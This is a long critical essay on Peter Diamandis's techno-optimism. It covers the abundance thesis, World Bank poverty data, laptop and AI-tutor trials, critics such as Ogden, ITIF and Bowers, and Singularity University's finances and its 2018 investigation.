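# Criticism of Peter Diamandis's techno-optimism and Singularity University

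## What Diamandis claims and the data he rests it on

Peter Diamandis (born 1961) is an American engineer, physician and entrepreneur who argues that technology will soon be able to meet the basic needs of everyone on Earth. In 1994 he founded the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs prize competitions and awarded its first $10 million in 2004 for a privately built spacecraft. In 2008 he and the inventor Ray Kurzweil started Singularity University (SU), a Silicon Valley education company. A few years later he started Abundance360 (A360), a paid programme with a yearly summit for executives and investors. Most readers know his argument from *Abundance: The Future Is Better Than You Think*, a 2012 bestseller written with the journalist Steven Kotler. Critics call it techno-utopian, meaning that it treats technology alone as enough to create a good society.

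### The abundance thesis

In *Diamandis offers his view of the future in Distinguished Speakers Series talk*, Johnson (2018) quotes Diamandis on his goal of a world where every person can have as much energy, water, health care, education and knowledge as they desire. This goes well beyond meeting basic needs, and Diamandis switches between the two goals fairly freely.

Diamandis's argument begins with what he calls exponential technology. In their latest book, *We Are as Gods*, Diamandis and Kotler (2026) use the term for any technology whose performance keeps doubling at regular intervals while its price falls. Their model case is Moore's law, the engineer Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a computer chip kept doubling at about the same cost. They argue that anything that becomes digital starts to improve at the pace of computing, because better computers make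 for better gene sequencers and better robots. They also argue that several of these technologies combined in one product speed each other up, an effect they call convergence. By their count, ten technologies were improving exponentially in 2012, including sensors, AI, robotics, 3D printing and biotechnology.

*Abundance* (2012) argues that technology can relieve scarcity by making resources cheaper to obtain. In a line quoted in the Kirkus review, the book claims that "few resources are truly scarce, they're mainly inaccessible." Its precedent is aluminium, which was a precious metal until electrolysis made it cheap to extract from bauxite, a common ore. The book predicts the same for seawater, once somebody finds a cheap enough way to remove the salt, and for sunlight, which offers more than 5,000 times the energy that people could use. On this account, better solar cells would make electricity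 cheap, and cheap electricity would make desalinated drinking water cheap, though each step is a separate engineering problem with its own cost.

Somebody also has to build these things and get them to people. A summary in the magazine Skeptic lists four forces that are supposed to do it:

- Exponential technologies themselves, which lower the cost.
- The do-it-yourself innovator. Small teams and hobbyists can now work in fields such as genetics and robotics that used to need a large laboratory.
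- The "technophilanthropist", a person who got rich from technology and spends the money on global problems. Bill Gates is the usual example.
- The "rising billion", the poor people who are coming online for the first time and who will, on this account, become customers and inventors as well as recipients of aid.

Three of the four are groups of people with motives, so the thesis is less mechanical than its critics sometimes make it sound. Read strictly, it is also a claim about capacity, since Diamandis and Kotler say that technology would soon give humanity *the ability* to meet everyone's basic needs. A world can have that ability and still leave people hungry, and much of the later dispute is about the gap between having the ability and using it.

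### The six Ds

In *Bold* (2015), their second book, Diamandis and Kotler describe six stages that a product passes through on an exponential curve, each with a name beginning with D. Diamandis likes to illustrate the stages with photography and the fall of Kodak, the film company whose engineer Steven Sasson built a digital camera in 1975 and which filed for bankruptcy in 2012.

In a hypothetical example, an image sensor good enough for family snapshots costs $10,000 at the start, and its price halves every two years. After *t* years it costs 10,000 ÷ 2^(*t*/2) dollars.

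Photography is *digitized* when a sensor turns light into numbers, which computers can store and copy. The *deceptive* stage follows. After four years the sensor's price has fallen from $10,000 to $2,500, which is still too expensive for families, and a manager at a film company who looks at the sales figures sees nothing to worry about. The sensor costs about $310 after ten years and about $78 after fourteen, and at some point between the two it undercuts film and becomes *disruptive*. Pictures are then *demonetized* because, with no film to buy or develop, one more photograph costs practically nothing. After twenty years the sensor costs less than $10, so phone makers build it in and the separate camera *dematerializes*. After thirty years it costs about 31 cents, and photography is *democratized*, since nearly anyone with a phone has a camera.

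The deceptive stage is the useful part of this because the rate of change is the same in year four as in year twenty, and people who judge by the size of the market will miss it. But photography is a favorable example. A photograph is information, so it can exist without film, paper or a dedicated camera, while drinking water, houses and a nurse's working hours can't dematerialize. For most of the goods on Diamandis's list, the six Ds can make the related equipment and know-how cheaper, which may or may not be the expensive part.

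### Data-driven optimism

Diamandis calls his outlook data-driven optimism, which is also the title of a chapter in *We Are as Gods*. It combines a set of statistics with a psychological explanation of why people don't believe them.

The statistics show that poverty and child mortality are falling and people are living longer. Diamandis drew much of this from Matt Ridley, the British science writer whose book *The Rational Optimist* came out in 2010, two years before *Abundance*. Ridley argued that living standards had risen for centuries while educated people kept predicting ruin, and he measured prosperity by how long people must work to buy a good. An hour's work at the average wage bought about ten minutes of reading light in 1800 and buys about 300 days of it now. Diamandis and Kotler adopted both Ridley's long view and his idea of prosperity as time saved. But Ridley attributed progress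 to people trading goods and ideas and specialising in what they do well, while Diamandis attributes it to exponential technology, which lets him expect much faster progress in the future than in the past.

Diamandis also cites current breakthroughs alongside the long-run charts. The 2026 book opens with a retinal implant called PRIMA. In a trial of 32 people with a common form of blindness, the implant improved average eyesight from 20/450 to 20/160 (the US threshold for legal blindness is 20/200). This is evidence of what engineers can now do, but little evidence of how many of the people who need the implant will get one.

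Diamandis and Kotler think the record since 2012 has proved them right. They write that exponential technology "has made good on this promise", and they point to income, food, energy, education and healthcare as evidence, which can be checked against official figures.

### What the official figures show

Poverty has indeed fallen over the long term. World Bank economists count people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day, adjusted for what money buys in each country. Mahler (2026) reports in *Extreme Poverty* that about 60 percent of humanity was below that line in 1950 and about 10 percent is today, but cautions that the early figures are extrapolations with a lot of uncertainty. The World Bank's *Poverty* puts the number of extremely poor people at around 2.3 billion in 1990 and 811 million in 2026.

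Health also improved. The United Nations estimates that deaths before the age of five fell from more than 90 per 1,000 births in 1990 to 37 in 2023, though the decline has been slower since 2015 than in the previous fifteen years. The World Health Organization put global life expectancy at 66.8 years in 2000 and 73.1 in 2019. Covid reduced it to 71.4 by 2021, but it has since recovered most of that loss.

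The decline in poverty has slowed sharply. The latest full count, which the World Bank (2026) published in September, is 824 million poor people in 2024, or 10.1 percent of the world's population, with a projection of 9.8 percent for 2026. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) describes progress as at a standstill, with the rate where it was in 2019, and estimates that 243 million fewer people would be poor today had the pace of 2000–13 continued. It projects that, at the past decade's growth rates, both the rate and the number will be higher in 2030 than now. The World Bank's *Atlas of Global Development* (2026) reports that 15 of 26 development indicators show their slowest progress on record.

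In June 2025 the World Bank raised its extreme poverty threshold from $2.15 to $3 a day, so these numbers aren't directly comparable with those published earlier. The revision itself added 125 million people to the count, as the Our World in Data article reprinted in bne IntelliNews' *Extreme poverty falling steadily* (2025) explains. *Global extreme poverty rate fell from 2022 to 2025*, published by Human Progress, quotes the Bank's notice, which attributes the revision to new price comparisons, new household surveys and new national poverty lines. Together these raised the 2022 rate from 9.0 to 10.5 percent. The Bank recalculates earlier years on the new line, so the long decline still appears, but small changes are less reliable. The September 2026 update lowered the 2024 estimate by 0.3 percentage points, mostly because of a new survey in South Asia, and that correction is as large as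 the entire fall now projected between 2024 and 2026.

The statistics give Diamandis less support on what caused the long decline in extreme poverty. China went from a billion extremely poor people in 1990 to almost none by 2015, and India followed about a decade behind. The charts in the World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon* show much more modest progress when those two countries are excluded. The Bank's economists credit broad economic growth in East and South Asia. Technology in general surely contributed to that growth, which gives Diamandis some support, but the poverty figures don't show how much of the decline came from better machines, trade or government policy. Of the 43 countries that Mahler finds off course for reducing extreme poverty to 10 percent by 2050, 33 suffer from conflict, poor economic management or high levels of corruption.

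Diamandis and Kotler write that growth in computing power jumped to tenfold a year between 2012 and 2022. Chips did not get ten times better every year, and a figure that high sounds more like growth in the total computation that AI developers bought for their largest models, which rose partly because they spent more money. Whatever the right number, computing power grew rapidly in the same years that poverty reduction slowed. The two trends can therefore diverge for a decade, which is awkward for Diamandis because his thesis depends on a connection between them. This doesn't show that technology failed the poor, since a pandemic and several wars intervened and China had few extremely poor people left to lift out of poverty.

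The World Bank reports in *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world* that average consumption worldwide has risen by about 70 percent since 1990, but by only 10 percent among people in extreme poverty, from $1.80 to $1.95 a day. This gap is weaker evidence against Diamandis than it seems, because part of it is built into the measure. Anyone who gets past $3 a day leaves the group, so the group's average can never rise above $3 however many people escape extreme poverty. An optimist should be more troubled that consumption among the extremely poor fell over the last ten years.

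The Bank's projections depend almost entirely on which past trend they extend. If every country repeated South Korea's historical pace, extreme poverty would fall to 1.2 percent by 2050. If each stays on its current path, Mahler calculates, it will rise to around 15 percent, adding more than 600 million people. Diamandis and Kotler gave themselves roughly a generation in 2012, so their deadline has not passed and the figures do not refute them. But the figures don't support the claim "made good on this promise" either, at least for the poorest tenth of the world. Diamandis himself seemed to accept that work remained when, in *Tech's Trust Problem Is a Product Problem* (August 2026), he singled out a follower's call to "prove out the abundance thesis" in health, housing, education and the cost of living as the best advice to technology companies.

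### Why people worry, and whether they are right to

Diamandis says many people think the world is getting worse, despite the improvements he describes, because human brains evolved to look for danger. *We Are as Gods* describes the brain as a prediction engine that evolved in times of scarcity and floods the body with stress hormones when something unexpected happens. On this account, rapid change keeps triggering that response, and frightening headlines add to it. *Alignment, Containment, and Fear* (Diamandis, 2026), a November newsletter, makes the same argument about fear of AI and says that people give negative news ten times as much attention as positive news.

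He is right that people misjudge the trends. Our World in Data, a research site that the economist Max Roser runs at Oxford, reports a survey in which most people did not know that child mortality in poor countries was falling, though it had halved in twenty years. But the same survey suggests that brain wiring, which people everywhere share, is not the whole explanation. People in countries that were poor a generation ago knew much more about the decline in global poverty than people in rich countries did. Their own experience presumably made a difference.

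Roser has a simpler explanation, quoted in The Guardian's *The scientists with reasons to be cheerful* (2015): "Things that happen in an instant are mostly bad." An earthquake makes the news, but a tiny yearly drop in child deaths never does, even when thirty years of such drops add up to an enormous change. On this view, even a calm newspaper reader would get too dark a picture of the world, and the remedy is better statistics.

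Both explanations are about where beliefs come from, and neither can settle whether a particular belief is true. If the strong version of the bias explanation is correct, people would worry about a danger whether or not it was real. Their worry would then be no evidence either way, and we would have to judge the danger on other evidence.

Diamandis acknowledges that there are problems, "but ultimately, we knock them down," as he said in his TED talk *Abundance is our future* (Diamandis, 2012). He has figures to answer someone who thinks that global poverty is higher than it was in 1990, so he hardly needs his psychological argument there. But he has no comparable data on an event that has never happened, and the psychological argument alone can't answer someone who worries about one.

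## Objections about poverty, inequality and technological fixes

A reader can accept every chart in *Abundance* and still think Diamandis has picked the wrong remedy. Timothy Ogden of the Financial Access Initiative at New York University reviewed the book in 2012 for the magazine *Stanford Social Innovation Review*. In the review, *Techno-Optimists Beware*, he calls the book "techno-utopianism at its worst" and says he threw it across the room.

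### Technological fixes

Ogden thinks that Diamandis and Kotler mistake symptoms for problems. A village can own a good pump and still lack clean water because nobody pays the mechanic, so dirty water doesn't always mean that equipment is missing. Diamandis and Kotler partly acknowledge this, writing that community support matters most in any water project and that maintenance workers need incentives. But Ogden complains that they treat these as things we already know, as if only the technical breakthrough were missing. He asks what technology, by the same logic, will fix injustice, since we already know that people are created equal.

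Ogden also criticizes Diamandis and Kotler's prediction that everyone will soon own a 3-D printer and print goods at home instead of waiting a day for a FedEx package. He calls this a "1 percent problem" and asks what 3-D printing does for the billions of people without easy access to electricity.

Rick Burnette, a development worker who reviewed the book about a decade later, gives a clearer example in *'Abundance' by Peter H. Diamandis and Steven Kotler*. He points out that lead pipes still serve up to 10 million American households, although several affordable ways of removing lead from water already exist. But he was also surprised to find the book less enamored of gadgets than its reputation suggests. Diamandis and Kotler concede that high-tech farming can't feed nine billion people by itself. They cite a United Nations report in which agroecology, a set of mostly low-tech farming methods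 modelled on natural ecosystems, raised yields by an average of 80 percent across projects in 57 countries.

Ogden cares most about the example of One Laptop per Child, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project that supplied cheap, durable laptops to schoolchildren in 40 countries. Diamandis and Kotler praised it. Ogden thought that anyone who praised it without evidence that the laptops helped had failed a basic test of seriousness.

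The best evidence comes from Peru, which distributed about 900,000 of these laptops. The government assigned poor rural primary schools to the programme at random, so researchers could compare similar schools with and without laptops. In *Technology and Child Development* (2017), Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues studied 318 schools after 15 months. The programme had raised the number of computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18, and the children used them a good deal at school and at home, but they did no better in maths or language. The researchers found some signs of better general reasoning but considered them inconclusive. An early version of the paper came out in 2012, in the same month as *Abundance*, so Diamandis and Kotler could not have used it. But they could have noticed that nobody had yet shown a benefit, which was Ogden's complaint.

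Fifteen months might be too short, since teachers need time to learn how to use new equipment. *Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) followed another 531 schools from the same lottery for ten years, 296 with the programme and 235 without. It found no significant effect on test scores, on finishing primary or secondary school, or on going to university. A summary for the Cato Institute, *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (2026), rules out any gain in second-grade scores above 0.05 standard deviations, which would move a child from the middle of the class to about the 52nd percentile. The share of pupils who advanced to the next grade fell by one percentage point.

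The comparison schools later got laptops too, about 0.4 per pupil by 2019, which could hide a benefit. But the result was the same for older pupils, who attended school when the gap in access was wider.

A survey of 140 of the schools suggests why so little happened. The government expected teachers to take a 40-hour course. Many did, but they were no more skilled with computers afterwards and used them only slightly more in lessons. The children took the laptops home and became good at using that particular model, which had no internet connection.

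Ogden was right about the laptops, then, but other technology may still help poor schools. *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same study, mentions research by Lakdawala and colleagues on Peruvian schools that received internet access. Scores there rose by only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations after a year, but by 0.06 to 0.11 after five years. That research did not assign schools at random, so it is weaker evidence, but it fits the idea that some technologies bring benefits slowly, once people find a use for them.

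Commenting under Ogden's review, Rosen (2012) pointed out that mobile phones began as a luxury for a few rich people and went on to create upward mobility "in India and beyond." Rosen gave no figures, but the example is strong because Ogden, in his joke about 3-D printers, assumes that a rich person's gadget will stay one. Phones probably did better than school laptops because people already had a use for them and chose to buy them.

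Phones also spread much faster than some things poor people need more. When *Abundance* appeared, more people had a mobile phone than a clean toilet, and 2.5 billion had no clean toilet. Diamandis hopes for a toilet that needs no water and turns waste into power and fertilizer. It wouldn't need sewers, but somebody would still have to pay for it, install it and maintain it.

Ogden much preferred Philip Auerswald's *The Coming Prosperity*, published the same year as *Abundance*, which puts entrepreneurs at the center and treats technology as their tool. Auerswald (2012), however, called *Abundance* "a thrilling read" and the perfect companion to his own book in *taking scare out of scarcity*.

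### Who gains

*Reflections on Abundance*, an essay on the blog Utopia or Dystopia, questions who will benefit even if the technology works. It expresses hope that Diamandis's predictions come true, but says that inequality "gets barely a mention" in the book and that Diamandis does not address technological unemployment, the loss of jobs to machines. The point about unemployment is slightly unfair, because Bowers (2014), in *Review of Abundance*, found a few pages headed "Robotics, AI, and the Unemployment Line" in the afterword, next to short discussions of cybercrime and bioterrorism. They lead to the conclusion that "putting the brakes on technology just won't work," which is a reason not to try to stop automation but doesn't help people who lose their jobs to it.

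The essayist is especially suspicious of the technophilanthropists, the rich donors who are expected to fund much of the progress. Diamandis admires the educational and cultural legacy of Andrew Carnegie, the nineteenth-century steel magnate, but doesn't mention that Carnegie earned ten thousand times as much as his lowest-paid workers. The essayist thinks Diamandis wants to remove the ugliest poverty and leave the rest of the gap between rich and poor alone, which would make it easier to feel comfortable about owning a private jet. That may be true, but a child who no longer lives in a garbage dump has gained a great deal, whatever the donor's motives.

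The essay's better argument is that the same invention can help a poor country and hurt many workers in a rich one. Mobile phones had very little to replace in Africa, while in America they replaced landlines that already worked. Likewise, a medical app is pure gain in a district with no nurse, but in the United States millions of people make their living from such work, and schools and governments had spent years urging students to go into nursing.

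Averages can hide this. If five workers in a town earned $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $100,000 a year, their average income would be $40,000 and their median income, which is what the person in the middle earns, would be $30,000. If new software then doubled the top earner's income to $200,000 and changed nothing for the other four, the average would rise 50 percent to $60,000, while the median would stay at $30,000. The essayist gives a real case, quoting the journalist John Cassidy's observation in 2011 that a typical American man in full-time work earned almost exactly what his counterpart had earned in 1972.

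Diamandis's best reply is that people care about what their money buys. If a middle-income worker spends $3,000 a year on things that technology makes free, she is $3,000 better off on the same pay. Income figures can miss some of this benefit. But a $3,000 rise in rent would cancel it, and if she loses her job to software, cheap entertainment won't make up for $30,000 in lost wages.

Diamandis can also say that the book is about destitution, and that the gap between a nurse and a billionaire is a different problem. The essayist accepts much of this, calling globalization and cheap computing a "miracle" for the world's poor, above all in China and India. This answers the objection well for a family living on $3 a day, but not for the American nurse.

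### How fast and how far

Some of Diamandis's critics share his enthusiasm for technology. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, describes itself as techno-optimist. A sceptic from ITIF appeared with Diamandis when he promoted the book on the public radio show On Point, and ITIF published a rebuttal afterwards.

Diamandis and Kotler promised that within a generation people would have goods "once reserved for the wealthy few." ITIF rebutted this with an estimate of income growth. It put the median income worldwide at about $800 a year and growth in global productivity (output per hour of work) at about 3.5 percent a year. After a generation of 25 years, the median income would be 800 × 1.035²⁵, or roughly $1,900. ITIF then doubled the growth rate to 7 percent, which it says no period has reached, not even the Industrial Revolution. That gives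 800 × 1.07²⁵, a little over $4,000. This would be a large gain for anyone who started on $800, but it would not be enough to buy the goods Diamandis and Kotler promised.

The calculation favors Diamandis by assuming that the median grows as fast as productivity, when it did not grow at all in the town of five workers. But it also leaves out some gains, because productivity figures include little of the value of free goods, such as online lessons. Diamandis can fairly add that value, but not every fall in the price of solar panels or medical tests, because price-adjusted growth figures already include most of those savings.

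ITIF attributes the gap to the fact that Moore's law covers only information technology, the smaller part of the economy. Construction productivity had been falling for two decades. ITIF also thinks Diamandis badly underrates government. Intel sold much of its early output to the Pentagon, and Sergey Brin was working under a federal research grant when he came up with Google. ITIF estimates that if every billionaire gave away half of their fortune over twenty years, the total would be at most $30 billion a year, and most of it would rightly go to social causes rather than research. The US government was spending $145 billion a year on research and development. This is a serious problem for a theory that gives rich donors such a large role, though Diamandis could drop that role and keep most of his thesis.

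ITIF's claim that innovation keeps getting harder has held up less well. It argued that curing Alzheimer's is much harder than inventing the light bulb, and that the easy medical discoveries have already been made. In August 2026 Diamandis could point to AI-designed protein binders, molecules built to attach to a chosen protein, that worked 22 to 35 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 15 percent for the human baseline. If AI makes research cheaper, past growth rates are a poor guide to future ones, although faster drug discovery would still not change the construction industry.

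Chet Bowers, who wrote about education and ecology, would object even if the predicted growth happened. He argues that there is no single list of human needs for technology to meet, because cultures differ in what they value and how they meet their needs. He wants to protect what he calls the cultural commons, the skills and knowledge that people pass on face to face and mostly without money, such as growing food, healing, crafts and language. Diamandis and Kotler are excited about a lab-on-a-chip, a phone-sized device that runs medical tests, but Bowers replies that it would force many communities to change how they understand illness and who takes part in healing. He also calls the laptop project "cultural colonization."

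Bowers admits that some of these traditions involve exploitation and discrimination, but he offers no way to decide when a tradition matters more than a diagnosis. Most parents of a feverish child would presumably want the test. The results from Peru also count somewhat against his view of technology as a colonizing force, since the laptops barely changed what happened in the classroom, although the researchers measured scores and skills rather than customs.

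Bowers's ecological point is stronger. Diamandis and Kotler acknowledge that the American consumer lifestyle damages nature at an unsustainable rate, yet they promise goods to everyone who needs them "or desire[s] them," and desire has no obvious upper limit. Cleaner energy and products that use less material would reduce the damage done by each purchase, but the total could still rise if people bought enough more. Bowers complains that the book never discusses consuming less.

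### Diamandis's answer in 2026

Diamandis had earlier given the distribution problem only a few pages in an afterword, but by August 2026 he was describing it at greater length. In his essay on public trust in technology companies, he reports that 71 percent of Americans oppose having a data center in their community, and he tells the industry that "the backlash is economic, not philosophical." He writes that people hear the heads of AI companies warn that half of entry-level knowledge workers will lose their jobs, and that they watch technology leaders go from billionaire to trillionaire while the minimum wage hardly moves. He also lists AI models that escape containment among the public's grievances, which seems inconsistent with his remark that nobody cares about alignment.

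He proposes that companies stop asking for trust and deliver results people can feel. His examples are a cancer diagnosis in minutes instead of weeks, a $400,000 house 3-D printed for $80,000, an electricity bill cut in half and a free tutor for every child on Earth.

This is a better answer than his older one about falling prices, because housing and healthcare are the expenses most likely to use up what people save on electronics. A cheaper house would matter far more to the worker earning $30,000 than to the one earning $200,000. (A printed house could still be expensive, because printing lowers the cost of construction but not of land.) But none of these four products raises wages, gives displaced workers an income or changes who owns the companies. Diamandis has accepted the critics' explanation of why people are angry but still responds with the abundance thesis.

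He predicts that if Anthropic, a leading AI company, starts curing diseases, "no regulator will touch them." He means this as encouragement, but readers who worry about the power of very rich companies may not take it that way.

Diamandis's promises are now concrete enough to check. It is too early to judge most of them, but researchers have already tested AI tutors in ordinary schools.

### A tutor for every child

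Diamandis wants the child of a billionaire and the poorest child in a slum to have equally good AI tutors. The most encouraging evidence for him is in *Teaching with Gemini*. Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI (2026) ran a trial with 1,763 pupils in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. They randomly chose half of the maths classes to use Google's Gemini tutor in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. In these lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, pairs of pupils used the tutor on a shared device, and the class then discussed what they had learned.

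Scores in those classes rose by 0.258 standard deviations relative to the others, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), translates the gain into 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. That figure is so high for about 12 hours of tutoring partly because pupils in poorer countries usually gain only about 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations in a year, by the same conversion.

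Pupils who were already good at maths gained the most. Each extra standard deviation of initial skill added 0.195 to the effect. On that estimate, a pupil one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, and a pupil one below gained only about 0.06. The researchers write that new classroom tools "frequently widen achievement gaps rather than close them," and that better AI alone won't solve this. They also say their intervention "is not a technological fix," because teachers designed the lessons and wrote the opening prompts. A field monitor at each school charged the devices and handled technical problems.

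In a Tennessee trial, the problem was getting children to talk to the AI tutor at all. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports the two-year trial, which took place in 18 middle schools with pupils who were behind in maths. Some grades spent their daily remedial sessions on Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, with its AI tutor Khanmigo one click away. The other grades continued with their usual mix of teaching and other software.

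Pupils assigned to Khan Academy gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, the site's founder, stresses the higher estimate of 0.14 for pupils who took part actively for a full year. Oreopoulos and Low report that, on either figure, the gains look much like those from Khan Academy without AI. Nearly every pupil tried Khanmigo, the site's AI tutor, once, but the typical pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in only 17 percent of sessions that included a mistake. Most of the messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on a suggested prompt.

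The program's low cost gives Diamandis's case some support. It cost about $15 per pupil per year. Human tutoring raises scores by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, but intensive versions often cost several thousand dollars, so the program delivered roughly a quarter of the benefit for less than a hundredth of the money. Most of that benefit probably came from regular practice in supervised sessions, and very little from the software tutor that was supposed to be the breakthrough.

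Oreopoulos told the education news site Chalkbeat that a "keen, engaged student" can already use the technology as a good tutor, but most students don't use it that way. Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to start automatically during practice. The change came too late for the trial to measure whether it helps.

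## Singularity University's business and culture

Diamandis also built an organization, Singularity University (SU), to put his ideas into practice. Small teams of students spent their summers there looking for ways to use exponential technology on problems such as landmines and rural healthcare. SU's history is only a rough test of the abundance thesis, because a school can get into trouble for reasons unrelated to what it teaches.

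### From summer school to company

SU opened in 2009 at NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley. Despite its name, it is not an accredited university. Nextgov's *New university concentrates on IT* (2009) describes a nine-week curriculum in ten fields, including biotechnology, computing and forecasting. Google gave $1 million to help start it, and students had to pay $25,000 each, according to Digital Trends' *From Google And NASA, Singularity U*.

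This summer course, the Graduate Studies Program (GSP), soon grew to ten weeks. In *Singularity University summer GSP now free*, SU's chair of computing and networking describes it as of 2015. It took 80 students, typically from more than 30 countries, with only 10 to 15 percent from North America. They spent five weeks in lectures on a dozen fields of technology and five in teams, trying to start a project. SU told them to aim for projects that could help a billion people within ten years.

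The model had admirers in the business world. Hagel and Brown (2013), in *When the professor works at Google*, wrote that SU "may well be the future of higher education."

SU's leaders began converting it from a charity in 2012, and from 2013 it operated as a benefit corporation, a for-profit company that commits to a public purpose. Higher Ed Dive reported that SU tightened its control over student projects while it was planning the change. It could now demand part-ownership of software that students developed, and it could stop alumni from turning a project into a company if they weren't "in good standing." Some faculty members thought this would help SU keep up with the technology, while others thought it would cripple the exchange of knowledge. In December 2012, SU also announced that it had bought the Singularity Summit, an annual AI conference, which took it further into the events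 business (Singularity University, 2012).

The GSP still depended largely on outside funding. Singularity University (2015) announced that Google would pay $1.5 million a year for two years so that people who applied directly could attend for free. Sponsors already paid for many of the other students, who won their places in competitions, so SU's most idealistic programme brought in almost no tuition. Sarah McBride, a reporter for Bloomberg Businessweek, later found that Google's grant covered about half of the GSP's costs. That implies a total of about $3 million a year, or $37,500 for each of 80 students.

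### "Create scarcity to sell abundance"

In November 2015 Nikola Danaylov, a blogger and podcaster who uses the name Socrates, published a talk called *The Emperor Has No Clothes*. He summed up Singularity University's business model as "Create scarcity to sell abundance."

Danaylov was sympathetic to SU. He calls *Abundance* brilliant, says he loves SU, and gave the talk at a meetup SU had organized in the Netherlands. He also mentions that Singularity Hub, SU's news site, never called him back about a job as a staff writer, which some readers may see as a source of bias.

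Danaylov's main evidence was SU's refusal to publish its hundreds of recorded lectures. Several people told him that SU withheld them because some faculty feared nobody would then pay to attend. MIT, Stanford and Harvard took the same risk when they put many of their courses online for free. Danaylov also says that SU's price for an event had risen from around $100,000 to between $250,000 and $500,000.

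Danaylov then judges SU by the six Ds, the stages through which Diamandis says digital products become cheap and universal. He argues that SU was not digitized, since his own amateur YouTube channel had more traffic, and not dematerialized, since it still brought people to a room to lecture them, which he calls a thousand-year-old model. It was not demonetized, because its prices were rising, or democratized, because it was a top-down organization that sold to executives. He uses the other two Ds mostly as jokes, calling SU "deceptive" for selling something it doesn't have and "disruptive" to its customers' bank accounts. Diamandis, however, uses "deceptive" only to describe a technology whose early growth looks too small to matter.

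SU could reply that executives pay not only for lectures but also to spend a week with experts and one another, which nobody can copy the way they copy a photograph. This is a reasonable defence of the price, though it means accepting that some valuable things stay scarce however good the technology gets. It doesn't apply to the videos, which SU could have given away at practically no cost.

Rob Nail, SU's chief executive, phoned Danaylov about a day and a half after the talk went online. According to Danaylov, Nail told him that some of his points were good and some were bad, but did not say which.

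### A billion people

Danaylov also judged SU by its own target of helping a billion people in ten years. He argued that if SU were on course, it should already have reached 125 to 250 million people, and that it was "not even close." He doesn't explain how he got these figures, but they fit a total that doubles every year, from 125 million in year seven to 250 million in year eight and a billion in year ten.

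The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. If the total doubled every six months instead, SU would have needed to reach only about 16 million people by year seven, and Diamandis could have said it was still in the deceptive stage. But that explanation only works until the deadline, and the first teams' ten years ran out in 2019.

SU's best evidence of success is the organizations its alumni built. In Singularity University's *$32 Million in Series B Funding, with WestRiver Group and Boeing* (2018), the company counts 59 active startups and nonprofits that it had supported, and says that six of them and others like them had raised a total of $290 million. One of the better-known ones is Getaround, which lets people rent out their own cars. Helping to start a company like that is a real achievement for a summer school, but more convenient car rental is not among the basic needs that Diamandis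 promises to meet.

Matternet, which a GSP team started in 2011, comes closer. Its purpose was to fly medicine by drone to places such as African villages where people often walk 20 miles or more to a clinic. By 2018 SU was describing Matternet's business as automated delivery for hospitals, which is useful but seems to serve different customers. Another team, of women from Italy, Australia and Peru, designed a cheap landmine detector that people could assemble on site.

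These figures don't measure how many people SU helped. Money raised reflects what investors expect, and the 5,059 "impact initiatives" that SU also counted in 2018 could be almost anything. There is also no comparison group, and people admitted to a selective programme for ambitious founders might well have founded something without it.

The GSP offers some support for Diamandis's faith in small teams, but much less for the idea that their solutions will spread to a billion people.

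### The 2018 investigation

McBride's investigation of SU came out on February 15, 2018. She reported that Google had ended its annual grant and that SU had suspended the GSP and dismissed 14 of its roughly 170 staff. She also reported a theft by a financial controller, a discrimination complaint, and a former student's allegation that a teacher had sexually assaulted her, which the teacher denied.

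McBride reported the theft as fact, while the assault and the discrimination are allegations. Bloomberg's November 2019 news report *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits* says only that several executives "have been accused" of wrongdoing that included theft and fraud. It dates the alleged assault to 2013.

On the day McBride's article appeared, SU announced that it had raised $32 million from investors led by Boeing and WestRiver Group, an investment firm. Erik Anderson, WestRiver's founder, replaced Diamandis as chairman. Diamandis stayed on the board and took the title of executive founder.

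Two days later, Nail (2018) gave SU's side in *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article*. He objected most to the account of Google's withdrawal. He said SU had decided to postpone and redesign the GSP months before Google made any decision, and that Google then reduced its funding only because there was no programme to fund that year. He added that Google still supported another of SU's startup projects and was open to reconsidering the GSP after the relaunch.

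Some of this is plausible. The agreement SU announced in 2015 covered only two years, so Google could stop paying without breaking a promise. But Nail's word "reduced" seems to understate the change, since Bloomberg says Google ended its support for the programme in 2017. Bloomberg also reported that in late 2019 SU's website still listed a Google manager as an adviser, although Google had said the year before that she had left the advisory board.

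The order of events also bears on why 14 people lost their jobs. McBride linked the dismissals to Google's decision, while Nail says the employees had nothing to work on once SU had postponed the GSP. He adds that letting them go was for their benefit as well as SU's.

He treats the misconduct as a thing of the past, writing that many of the accusations concern "a predecessor organization" (the original nonprofit) and people who were no longer at SU. But according to Bloomberg, Nail had been running SU since about 2011, and Diamandis had been chairman until that same week, so the leadership stayed the same when SU changed its legal form.

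Nail says that SU doesn't tolerate discrimination and that outside audits have repeatedly found its employment practices "consistent and compliant." He doesn't name the auditors or describe what they examined. He gives no specific answer about the theft or the alleged assault. He may have had legal reasons to say little about individuals, but he could still have explained what SU had since changed to protect its students and its money.

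The misconduct has no bearing on whether solar panels or gene sequencers will keep getting cheaper, so it isn't evidence against the abundance thesis. The end of the free GSP is more relevant. The GSP was just the kind of project that Diamandis's technophilanthropists were supposed to fund, and its very rich sponsor stopped paying despite already knowing the program well. This is only one grant, but it supports ITIF's argument that philanthropy is too small for the job.

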